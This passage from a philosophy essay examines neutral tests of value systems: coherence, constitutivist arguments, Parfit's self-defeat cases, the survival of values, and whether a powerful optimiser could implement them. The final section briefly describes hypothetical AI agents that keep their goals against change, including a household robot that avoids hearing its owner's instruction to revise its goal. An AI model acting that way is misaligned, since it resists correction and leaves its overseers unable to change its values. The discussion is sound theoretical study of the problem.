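Coherence does rule out the donor's preferences as they stand. She can remove the cycle by dropping any one of its links:

| Preference dropped | Resulting order | The same as ranking by |
|---|---|---|
| School over clinic | Clinic, well, school | Saving lives |
| Clinic over well | Well, school, clinic | Reaching many people |
| Well over school | School, clinic, well | Widening choices |

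Each repair has the same effect as letting one of her three values decide everything. To choose a repair, she has to decide which value matters most, and requiring coherence doesn't help her do that.

Sharon Street, a constructivist who thinks that a person's reasons follow from her own value judgements, proposes that the more deeply held judgement should take priority when two conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes her example of a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgement about a long life has far more support from her other values, so she ought not to eat the chili.

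The same paper describes a case that this method can't settle. Someone judges that he ought to choose soup over salad and also that he ought to choose salad over soup, and holds both judgements equally weakly. The paper argues that on Street's view neither counts as a genuine judgement, which implausibly leaves him with no reason to choose either dish. If the donor's three values are equally deep, ranking them by depth won't settle her problem either.

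*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an essay about giving values to artificial intelligence, describes how a repair can go wrong. Someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom has to balance the two, which is complicated. She could make this much easier by dropping one completely, and the essay argues that a dropped value is unlikely to return. Her new values might be perfectly consistent, and she might have no wish to change them. But if people stop revising their values only when they no longer want to change them, then, in the essay's words, "the morality judges itself". Her endorsement would be a more stable version of the approval that every frame can get when judged by its own standards.

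A person can also remove a cycle without giving up any preference. John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. The cycle disappears if staying at home when he could have visited Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

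This seems reasonable in Maurice's case, but the donor could do the same. She could say that a school built instead of a clinic is a different outcome from a school built instead of a well. If people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, almost any preferences can be made consistent, and coherence rules out almost nothing. Broome concludes that there must be limits on the differences a person can rationally care about. Gustafsson agrees and says that Maurice may care about being a coward but not about the bare fact that another option was available.

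That is a sensible thing to say about Maurice, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, not about consistency, and people with different value systems may judge differently. For example, a man whose code requires him to honour whichever option he turned down might reject it. The coherence test can hardly distinguish between value systems without such limits, but adding them means it is no longer clearly neutral.

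### From consistency to morality

Some philosophers think that consistency demands much more than an orderly ranking. They argue that anyone who acts or values anything is already committed to certain moral conclusions. Alan Gewirth set out an argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which runs roughly as follows:

1. I act in order to achieve some purpose.
2. Since I have chosen that purpose, I regard it as good.
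3. I can't achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and some degree of wellbeing, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and wellbeing, which implies that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same ground, so I contradict myself unless I accept that they all have the same right.

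Gewirth argues that every agent must accept the conclusion from her own point of view. He doesn't start by assuming that anyone has rights. If the argument worked, it would be neutral and would rule out a great many value systems, including the malevolent ruler's.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. A goalkeeper needs the other team to miss, but he doesn't think they ought to miss or that he has a right to it. A burglar can likewise think he needs his freedom without thinking the police have a duty to leave him alone. Gewirth replies that an agent who denies having the right must accept that others may take his freedom away, which conflicts with his belief that he must have it. But the burglar can accept that no rule forbids the police to arrest him and still do everything he can to escape. He can also agree that police officers need their freedom as much as he needs his. These beliefs are consistent,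 and holding them doesn't commit him to granting anyone a right.

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from valuing rather than acting:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. They find these reasons in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a doctor or a citizen.
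3. A person can give up any particular identity, but she will always need some identity, because otherwise she would have no reasons to act at all.
4. She has this need because she is human, in the sense of being a reflective creature that acts for reasons.
5. So whenever she treats one of her identities as a source of reasons, she implicitly values her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public and can be shared, so she must also value the humanity of others.

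The conclusion is that anyone who values anything must value humanity. Step 5, however, seems to assume that if we value something, we must also value whatever makes it possible for us to value it. A detective who loves solving murders couldn't do so without murders, but she needn't value murder. Step 6 is also questionable. If "public" means only that other people can understand a reason, a torturer can understand why his victim wants to escape and still not want to help. If it means that one person's reasons have authority over everyone, the torturer can ask why he should accept that.

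Smith argues for a similar conclusion from the idea of an ideal agent, one so good at learning and at getting what it wants that nobody could criticise it from the standpoint of reason. It must be able to know what the world is like, however the world is, and to satisfy its desires, whatever they are. But if it wants to believe that grass is red, it can't both satisfy that desire and know that grass is green. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own ability to know things. By similar reasoning, it must want to protect the abilities of its future self. Other agents depend on it much as its future self does, so he thinks it must also want to help them and not interfere with them.

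The step from the future self to other people is hard to justify. My abilities are more secure if other people want to help me, but it doesn't follow that I want to help them. Smith answers that truly secure abilities require a world in which ideal agents all care about one another. This makes concern for others part of what "ideal" means, and a selfish person can ask why he should want to be ideal in that sense. The argument also ends by supporting basic education, healthcare, equal opportunity and the freedom to live as one pleases. Smith presents this as evidence that reason supports liberal morality, but a defender of ancestral custom might suspect that the premises already included liberal values.

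### Why be an agent?

Even if one of these arguments were valid, its conclusion might lack authority. In *Agency, Shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) imagines somebody who accepts that agents must aim at certain things but replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent" instead. A shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but lacks the features that are supposed to commit agents to morality. Enoch compares agency to chess. Players have to follow the rules, but this doesn't give people a reason to play chess rather than a slightly different game.

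Enoch argues against constitutivism, the view that some norms have authority over us because following or aiming at them is part of what it is to be an agent. Its defenders often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is deliberating about what to do, and so is already acting as an agent. But a prisoner who is forced to play chess can't escape the game either, and he might still have no reason to try to win. *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* (2019) accepts that the appeal to inescapability answers some versions of Enoch's objection, but argues that it leaves people alienated from the moral norms they are supposed to follow.

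In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides overestimate the shmagency objection because they misunderstand where the authority of agency's norms comes from. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right as a general point about reasons. A mother has a reason to feed her child even if she had no reason to become one.

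The shmagency objection therefore doesn't refute constitutivism, but the constitutivist still has to show which reasons agents have. This is much easier for the donor than for the burglar. The donor has a reason to get rid of her cycle because it could cost her money and leave her no better off by her own standards. Gewirth can tell the burglar that he contradicts himself by not respecting other people's rights, but it is hard to point to anything the burglar cares about that he would lose.

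### Coherent people with terrible values

If consistency doesn't lead to morality, there could be people with perfectly coherent values that almost everyone else would find absurd or appalling. Derek Parfit's example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much as on any other day, and he doesn't believe Tuesdays are special. Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

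Street defends the man by asking what his life would be like. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises her defence, describes two interpretations she considers. His indifference might end when Tuesday begins, in which case he would spend Tuesday trying to escape the agony he had arranged on Monday, and his earlier and later selves would in effect be working against each other. Or he might remain indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this version of him Indy and suggests that Indy wouldn't really suffer on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. His preferences then seem less irrational.

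The blog post objects that Indy isn't responding to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. The post suggests offering him a different choice, between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will make sure he suffers then, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, while choosing Tuesday would make him seem as irrational as Parfit's original man.

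This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the man seem reasonable, but it doesn't show that the man is incoherent. Someone who gives Tuesday's suffering no weight can still rank every possible week, and he need not be vulnerable to a money pump. If he is making a mistake, it is in what he cares about rather than in how his preferences fit together.

A consistent Caligula is a more troubling example. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, citing Allan Gibbard's 1999 discussion of Korsgaard, describes a hypothetical Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun and whose other judgements all fit this one. If a person's reasons follow from his own values, this Caligula seems to have a reason to torture people. By the same argument, a man who sees no reason to save a drowning child may have no reason to save her, even if he could do so without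 any sacrifice.

Street accepts conclusions of this kind. She calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" and holds that what matters to a person depends on the values that person happens to start with. Unlike the imagined Caligula, most cruel people also want friends, or admiration, or to think well of themselves, so their cruelty may well conflict with their other values. On Street's view, Caligula's victims and neighbours still have their own reasons to stop him, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has gone wrong by his own standards.

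Many people will find this unacceptable and conclude that Caligula must have a reason to stop, whatever he values. They may be right, but they would then need a standard other than coherence.

### How coherence does as a test

The weakest coherence requirements are the most neutral. Almost anyone can see the problem with the donor's cycle, whatever they think of clinics and schools. Completeness and continuity are more contentious because they rule out views that some people hold on moral grounds, such as a belief in absolute prohibitions.

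The test is binding on the donor because her own values give her a reason to get rid of the cycle. But those values don't determine which preference she should give up, and someone else with the same cycle could remove it differently without making a mistake. The Tuesday man's and Caligula's preferences are already consistent, so the test gives them no reason to change.

Coherence fails most clearly at discriminating between value systems. Every utility function describes a coherent value system, and reversing its preferences gives another, unless it is indifferent to everything. If coherence were all that made one frame better than another, Caligula's would be better than the donor's, since his is consistent and hers is not. Coherence is more plausibly one virtue of a value system among others. To rule out Caligula's values, one could look instead at what happens when he and others act on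 them, because even perfectly coherent aims can turn out badly by their own standard.

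## Is a value system worse if following it defeats its aims or ends its holders?

Critics of a value system often say that it would be a disaster if people lived by it. They could mean any of four things:

- People couldn't will that everyone act on it. If everyone bought only second-hand clothes, for example, there would soon be none to buy.
- It is self-defeating, which means that people who follow it achieve its aims less well than they otherwise would. Someone who cares only about being happy may end up less happy than a person with other interests.
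- It is self-effacing, which means that by its own standard people should believe something else. Suppose people who approve of lying whenever it does more good than harm misjudge the harm and lie too often. By their own standard, it might be better if they believed that lying is always wrong.
- Its holders die out. A sect whose members never have children will disappear unless it finds converts.

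A value system can be open to one of these charges but not the others. The person who buys only second-hand clothes gets what he wants, because plenty of other people buy new ones. The sect's members may also be achieving everything they hoped for.

### Willing a principle for everyone

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will to be universal laws. In one of his examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone who needed money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises and nobody could borrow this way. In another, a prosperous man sees no reason to help people in trouble. A world in which nobody helped strangers is possible, but Kant thought the man couldn't will it, since he might one day need help himself.

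Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that a few people could will a world in which nobody helps strangers. The rich and powerful have bodyguards and personal attendants, so they don't depend on the kindness of strangers. A Kantian can reply that people must choose without knowing whether they are rich or poor. The rich man could then no longer will such a world, but this requirement makes Kant's test much less neutral. Someone who believes that the strong owe nothing to the weak has no reason to ignore his own strength.

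The result also depends on how people word their principles. "Buy only second-hand clothes" fails, but "buy second-hand clothes as long as the shops have plenty" passes, and the same shopper could be acting on either. Even principles that clearly pass can conflict, since a Greek can will that everyone burn their dead fathers and a Callatian can will that everyone eat theirs.

### Failing by one's own aims

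Parfit focuses on whether theories fail in their own terms. He says that arguing against a theory in this way "needs no assumptions", because the critic judges the theory only by the aims it gives its followers. His main example is the self-interest theory, according to which it is rational for each person to make her own life go as well as possible for her.

He calls self-defeat indirect when trying to achieve a theory's aims, or being the kind of person who always pursues them, makes the results worse. He calls it direct when people succeed in doing what the theory requires and this makes the results worse. He also distinguishes cases of either kind by whether they affect one person or a whole group.

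| | One person follows the theory | Everyone in a group follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | A purely self-interested person has a worse life than she would with a different character | People who always aim directly at the best outcome bring about a worse one |
| Direct | Someone who always does what best serves her present aims never tidies up, and achieves less over the years | Parents who all favour their own children leave all the children worse off |

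Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed, and she would be happier if she worked a little less. But she could only be sure of stopping in time if she cared much less about her books, and then she would find her work boring and be even less happy. So if happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests.

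In another example, a man's car breaks down in a desert. He offers a passing stranger a large reward to drive him home, but he can pay it only once they arrive. He never does anything that he thinks will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He can't lie convincingly, so the stranger can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there. He would have done better if he were someone who kept promises even when doing so was worse for him.

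Parfit argues that such cases don't damage the self-interest theory. Its aim is for a person's life to go as well as possible, not for him to have a purely self-interested character. If such a character makes his life worse, the theory implies he should get rid of it if he can. If he keeps it, the theory is no more at fault than a doctor whose patient was advised to move to a healthier climate, stayed where he was and died.

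Consequentialists, who hold that everyone should aim for the best possible outcomes, can defend themselves in the same way. Most happiness depends on strong desires such as love for particular people, so the outcome would be worse if everyone were a "pure do-gooder" who cared only about the best outcome. A consequentialist can therefore recommend that people love their families and be strongly disposed not to kill or deceive anyone.

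Some people might be unable to change their character without also changing their beliefs. Suppose the man in the desert can't do anything he considers irrational. The self-interest theory then implies that he should try to believe a different theory, on which it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit denies that the self-interest theory would be failing in its own terms even then. This seems right if the question is whether a theory is true. A patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances, but her estimate is still too high. Self-effacement is a more serious fault in a code that people are supposed to teach their children and cite in arguments, because they can't do either openly while trying to believe something else.

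### The parents' dilemma

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, quotes Parfit's definition of direct collective self-defeat. A theory is self-defeating in this way when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will cause the aims it gives each person to be worse achieved than if nobody had.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a child and can't communicate with each other. Each can give either 5 units of some benefit to their own child or 10 to the other's child.

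| | Ben favours his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ana favours her own child | Each child gets 5 | Ana's child gets 15, Ben's gets 0 |
| Ana helps Ben's child | Ana's child gets 0, Ben's gets 15 | Each child gets 10 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child gets 5 more if Ana favours her own child, and the same is true of Ben and his child. According to what Parfit calls common-sense morality, people have special obligations to their children, parents, friends, pupils, patients and others close to them, and should usually put them before strangers. Ana and Ben both understand this morality and follow it correctly, so each favours their own child, and each child gets 5 instead of 10.

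Two selfish people are in the same situation when each can either take a small benefit or give the other a larger one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. The self-interest theory is therefore directly collectively self-defeating too, yet Parfit thinks this damages only common-sense morality.

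His explanation is that the self-interest theory is about what is rational for an individual. Each selfish person does better for herself than she would have by being generous, and suffers only because the other person is selfish too. If people were choosing one code for schools to teach everyone, self-interest would lead them to choose some kind of morality. But the self-interest theory was never meant to be such a code, whereas morality, on most accounts, answers the question of how everyone should act. Kant held a view of this kind, and so do constructivists. A morality is a bad answer to that question if everyone achieves its aims less well by successfully following it.

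Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. Ideally, people in such cases should act so that each person's moral aims are better achieved, so Ana and Ben should help each other's children. In practice some people won't cooperate, and he doesn't ask parents to let their children lose out for nothing. Suppose ten parents each have 5 units, which they can either give to their own child or put into a fund. The fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all ten children, so each child gets 1 unit for every parent who contributes.

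| Parents who pay in | Child of a parent who pays gets | Child of a parent who doesn't pay gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

Once six parents pay in, their children get more than the 5 units they would have had if nobody had paid. On the revised view, each parent ought to pay if she believes that at least six parents, including herself, will do so. Her love for her child won't be enough to make her pay, because if all ten are paying, she could raise her own child's share from 10 to 14 by keeping her money for him.

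### Has common-sense morality really defeated itself?

Ana might answer that her duty is to look after her child herself, so it doesn't matter that Ben could do more for him. Parfit has a version of the dilemma that addresses this answer, in which each parent can either benefit their own child or enable the other parent to benefit theirs even more. If both choose the first option, each can do less for their own child than if both had chosen the second.

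But people can have moral aims that don't depend on what anyone else does. If Ana's aim is never to put a stranger's child before her own, she has achieved it completely, and so has Ben. Parfit himself imagines a theory that values self-reliance and gives each person the aim of advancing her own interests by her own efforts. People who followed it wouldn't defeat that aim in a prisoner's dilemma, however badly off they became. He replies that common-sense morality isn't like this, because it matters whether children come to harm, and morality is not "a set of pointless rules". Ana could agree that harm to children matters and still think loyalty matters more. His argument is more convincing against parents who favour their children mainly so that the children do well.

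Parfit acknowledges that the argument also needs an assumption after all, namely that a moral theory must succeed when everyone follows it. Someone could deny this and treat her morality as a guide to what she owes her own family. His best answer is that if the parents could talk, common-sense morality would require Ana and Ben to promise to help each other's children, because exchanging promises is the best thing each can do for their own child. They would then also have to keep their word, which the man in the desert had no reason to do. So they ought to promise not to do the very thing they ought to do when the phone line is down. This is awkward for anyone who takes both promises and parental duties seriously.

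Love makes the revision harder to act on. Suppose two strangers each have four children, all in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two of the eight children live if both save one of their own, while six live if both save the other's. Parfit accepts that loving parents may find it impossible to let their own child die, and he thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children this way.

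Even where the argument succeeds, it gives people a reason to change only the self-defeating parts of their morality. People who all have the same aims can't defeat themselves in this way, because one person's success can't set back anyone else's aims. That is true of consequentialists, but it would also be true of a cult whose members all wanted as much suffering as possible.

### Values that die out

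Perhaps a cult like that wouldn't last. Small differences between groups can have large effects over time. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people hold different values, and one shrinks by 20 per cent each generation while the other grows by 20 per cent. After ten generations the shrinking group has about 107 members and the growing group has about 6,192, or 98 per cent of the total.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, discusses how selection affects moralities in *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). He thinks ideologies that demand celibacy from every follower, as the Christian sect of the Shakers did, are unlikely to survive. He expects much the same of movements that oppose having children, while religions that oppose birth control survive very well because their members have so many children.

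Tomasik compares this with the way evolution favours true beliefs about cliffs and poisonous berries. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who are wrong about a cliff die because of a fact about the cliff, but the Shakers' lack of children doesn't depend on whether celibacy is morally right. Tomasik doesn't press the comparison far. He suggests that a lasting morality needs a "strategic shell", meaning that its followers must plan and adapt intelligently, but he doubts that selection strongly favours any particular ideology inside the shell.

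Values can also spread when people adopt them from another group. Suppose that in each generation a quarter of the more fertile group's children adopt the less fertile group's values. After ten generations, about 831 people hold the less fertile group's values and about 349 hold the more fertile group's.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a fuller defence of values that sustain large populations in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that traditions such as private property, honesty and keeping contracts spread because groups that followed them could support more people, though hardly anyone understood why they worked. He thought abandoning them now would condemn much of humanity to poverty and death. If he was right, almost everyone has a reason to keep those traditions, but the reason is that poverty and death are bad. Hayek himself denied that whatever survives is good.

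Robin Hanson, another economist, thinks this process of selection has broken down. In *Our Big Oops* he writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease put them under constant pressure, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that drifted into harmful customs. Today, he argues, a single elite culture dominates the world, activists change its norms quickly, and cultures hardly ever die. Differences in fertility are the main pressure left. He calls the result cultural drift.

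Hanson thinks that if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will plausibly peak soon and then decline. Meanwhile, small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group grows about a thousandfold in 200 years, so these groups would dominate the world in a few centuries.

Trends like these may not last, but if they do, someone with secular, liberal values would have a reason to have more children or to get better at passing her values on. She would not have a reason to become Amish, because that would preserve somebody else's values. Hanson doesn't treat survival as overriding either. He notes that bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore the old pressures, but he calls the costs of doing so severe. He also expects the religious groups to become rich and peaceful once they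 have taken over, and then to drift themselves, so his argument doesn't identify values that would last for good.

### Continued co-existence

A participant in an online discussion of universal values made the much stronger claim that a utility function is irrational if pursuing it will eventually leave its holder unable to produce any more utility. In his view, the only goal that avoids this is to ensure "continued co-existence". He assumes that existing is better than not existing. He then argues, appealing to Kant, that people can make this a principle for everyone only if they include the existence of others, so they must care about others as they care about themselves.

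One problem is the idea of producing utility, because utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is only a record of how a person ranks outcomes. She can't run out of it, and an outcome can be a whole history of the world, including how it ends. Even if she thinks of utility as something to accumulate, lasting longer doesn't always give her more of it. If she wants the largest total and has to choose between 1 unit a year for 1,000 years and 5,000 units in a single year followed by nothing, she should choose the single year.

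Staying alive is also useful for almost any other unfinished aim, good or bad. The imaginary Caligula, for example, can't torture people for fun if he or everyone else is dead. So we can't conclude that a value system is better than others just because it gives its holder a reason to survive. If the universe eventually becomes unable to support life, nobody can ensure continued co-existence for ever, so every utility function would be irrational by the proposal's own standard.

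It is also hard to show that a being that wants to exist has a reason to want everyone else to exist, just as it was hard for Gewirth to show that the burglar's need for freedom gives everyone a right to it. A being might want to exist without wanting its principles to suit anyone else. If it needed other people's help, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but a being powerful enough to manage alone would not have that reason. Other participants in the discussion raised both objections.

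### When an ending is a success

In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. If one of the people who had worked to get rid of it had cared about nothing else, their success would have left her no reason, by her own standard, to go on living, but that wouldn't mean she had been irrational.

*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an online essay, describes antinatalism as the view that coming into existence is inherently harmful, so parents harm their children by having them. If everyone accepted this view and acted on it, humanity would die out in little more than a century. Antinatalists would regard that as a success, so they would not see the end of antinatalism's own holders as an objection to it.

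It matters to antinatalists who stops having children first. If only they stop, their view may disappear while everyone else keeps having children, which would be a failure by their own standard. They therefore have a reason to want their view to last until they have persuaded everyone else, but no reason to want it to last longer.

People can also lose to their rivals without being wrong. In 1835, two Māori groups invaded the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The Moriori, who lived there, had a long-standing law against killing and decided to keep it. The invaders killed many of them and enslaved the rest. Few people would conclude that the invaders had a better moral code.

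The same is true of slower changes. A reader commenting on *Future-proof ethics*, an online essay about finding values that will still look good to later generations, imagines a conservative Christian from several centuries ago looking at the present. He might find today's society very sinful, and his values going out of fashion wouldn't give him a reason to change his mind. The reader suggests that morality may have shifted without improving.

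### What can be said for survival

Hanson offers a more modest argument for caring about survival. Badly adapted lineages disappear, so people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need to make sure they have some. This applies to many value systems, because most people's moral aims are never finished. Someone who wants people to keep up their ancestors' practices, or to relieve suffering two hundred years from now, needs there to be people who can do it. If their way of life leaves nobody to carry on, they fail by their own standards.

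That mainly gives them a reason to change how they live. Like the man stranded in the desert, they may need different habits, or even different beliefs, to achieve the aims they already have. A Shaker who wanted there always to be Shakers would have a reason to recruit more energetically or to allow marriage. One who thought celibacy more important than the sect's future would have no such reason to allow marriage.

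Someone might also value survival for its own sake. As Fanciullo explains in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has this kind of value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do, and that anyone who responds to it properly will be disposed to ensure that humanity survives. Many people will find this convincing, but antinatalists can reject it without contradicting themselves. Frick's argument is also about the survival of humanity, which could continue even if any particular moral code disappeared.

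A better argument for a neutral test starts from uncertainty. As long as there are people, they can discover that their values were mistaken, and they could even decide that the antinatalists were right. Nobody can reverse extinction. Anyone who isn't sure which value system is best therefore has some reason to want people to be around to keep thinking about it. An antinatalist with doubts might accept this, but she would weigh the benefit of waiting against the harm to everyone born in the meantime, and if she were confident enough she would think the harm was greater. For everyone else it is a good reason to avoid extinction, but it applies equally to the Greeks and the Callatiae.

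## Does it count in favour of values that a powerful optimiser could carry them out?

Nobody has ever put a moral code into practice everywhere and in every detail, because people forget what they value, get tired and die. An optimiser, meaning an agent that effectively steers the world towards whatever outcomes it ranks highest, wouldn't have these limits. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked what values such an agent could act on, and many familiar values turn out to be too unclear or unstable.

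This might seem to count against those values, because the point of a value system is to guide action, and one that gives no guidance looks defective. People with rival frames could also agree about which value systems give guidance, whatever they think of the guidance.

### What an optimiser needs from a value system

Values are implementable if they are precise, stable and tractable enough for an optimiser to act on, which requires them to rank its options in every situation it could reach. "One person, one vote" has worked reasonably well because people can't copy themselves. If they could, a candidate might make a million copies of herself the night before an election, and the principle doesn't settle whether she would then have one vote or a million and one.

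Values must also keep their meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), discusses agents whose goals refer to things that no longer appear in their best theory. Suppose a missionary wants to save souls and then comes to believe that people have brains but no souls. She might decide that she had really cared about people's minds or characters, or that there is nobody left to save. De Blanc suggests matching the old picture to the new one so that counterparts behave as similarly as possible. This is easy for someone who wanted water and learns that water is H₂O, but the missionary can't do it because nothing in her new picture survives death as souls were supposed to.

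If an optimiser can rewrite its own program, its values must also be ones it would choose to keep. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it started to care about staples, so it has a reason to keep that goal. Some human values are less stable. Suppose a man divides the value of any sum of money by 1 plus the number of days he has to wait for it. He prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, which is worth only £55 to him now. But he prefers £110 in 31 days (worth £3.44 now) to £100 in 30 days (worth £3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, he will prefer the £100. If he could rewrite himself today, he would remove the impatience he expects to feel then.

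Stability makes it harder to learn better values. As Stuart Armstrong points out in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), an agent has to start with some motivations, because otherwise it would have no motivation to learn. But most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to them. Suppose a household robot has the goal of tidying the house until its owner tells it to care about something else. If it expects her to tell it to care about the garden, it has a reason to avoid hearing her.

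Finally, an optimiser must be able to work out what its values recommend. Suppose it wants the fairest way to divide 100 patients between two hospitals, and fairness depends on the whole arrangement. There are 2^100 possible arrangements, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all. The optimiser would have to settle for a good arrangement it could find quickly, so it would also need a standard for what is good enough.

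### Infinite gambles and infinite populations

Agents rarely know exactly what their actions will lead to, so an optimiser also needs a way to rank gambles. The usual way is by expected value, but some gambles have no finite expected value.

In a game that mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century, known as the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2^n units of whatever she values. Suppose she wins lives saved. The probability that the first head comes on toss *n* is 1/2^n, so the expected number of lives saved is

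(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit. An optimiser that ranks options by expected lives saved would therefore play the game rather than save a million lives for certain, even though the game has a 75% chance of saving four or fewer.

A second game uses the same tosses but saves an extra thousand lives, however the coin falls. It is obviously better, but both games have infinite expected value, and so does a one-in-a-million chance to play the first. The optimiser therefore can't use expected value to rank these three options.

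The optimiser could compare the first two games toss by toss and notice that the second always saves a thousand more lives. This doesn't work if the games use separate coins, because either could save more lives and the expected difference between them is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The optimiser also knows before the first toss that it would be dissatisfied with any result. Any prize it wins is finite, so it would give up the prize and something extra for another play.

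Some gambles are even worse behaved. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek describe one in *Vexing Expectations* (2004), in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2^n/*n* when *n* is odd and loses the same amount when *n* is even. If we calculate the expected value by adding the terms in the order of the tosses, we get 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69. If we put two losses after each gain, the same terms add up to about 0.35. We can get any total we like by choosing a suitable order, and the rules of the game give us no reason to prefer one order to another.

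An optimiser might run into undefined expected utilities even if it never gambles. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), De Blanc considers an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer could represent. He proves, under some further assumptions, that if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be by the agent's standards, the expected utility of every action it could take is undefined.

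The simplest remedy is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If the limit is 2^20, or about a million lives, the St Petersburg game is worth 21, because each of the first twenty tosses contributes 1 and all the later ones together contribute another 1. But saving two million lives is then no better than saving about a million. Someone who thinks every life matters equally can't accept this. She can't accept a gentler limit either, because it makes each additional life count slightly less than the one before.

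Infinite populations raise a similar problem even when nothing is uncertain. The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many people, whom we could number …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. In one world, everyone from number 1 upwards is happy and everyone else is miserable. A second world is the same except that person 0 is happy too. The second world seems better, since it is better for person 0 and worse for nobody. But it also has the same pattern of happiness as the first, shifted by one person, so if it doesn't matter who is happy, the two worlds are equally good.

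We could keep the judgement that the second world is better by weakening impartiality, so that it only requires us to be indifferent to swaps between finitely many people. Some complete rankings meet this weaker requirement and also count a change as an improvement whenever it helps someone and harms nobody. But William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so it isn't much use to an optimiser.

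Even finite populations are hard to rank. The following example is a version of an argument that goes back to Parfit.

| World | Who exists | Wellbeing of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people | 100 |
| B | The same million, plus 999 million others | 101 for the original million, 1 for the others |
| C | The same billion people as in B | 2 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because total wellbeing rises from 1.1 billion to 2 billion and everyone has an equal share. But many people think A is better than C, in which a billion people have lives barely worth living. People who accept all three comparisons rank the populations in a cycle, as the donor does with her clinic, well and school.

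Philosophers have proved several theorems about conflicts like this. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley (2019) writes that these theorems appear to rule out any formal definition of what is good for a population that doesn't violate strong human intuitions. He concludes that AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. They should be uncertain about their objectives, for example by leaving some outcomes unranked. Eckersley therefore keeps the intuitions and gives up the demand for a verdict in every situation. A machine without a verdict must still do something, but it could ask people or choose the option that is easiest to undo.

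### What passing the test shows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip machine famous as an example of a capable agent with a worthless goal. A powerful optimiser could easily carry out that goal. Its designer would have to decide whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip, but she could choose arbitrarily without losing anything important. If she chose just as arbitrarily what counts as being a good friend or treating people with respect, she would probably leave out much of what makes friendship and respect worth having.

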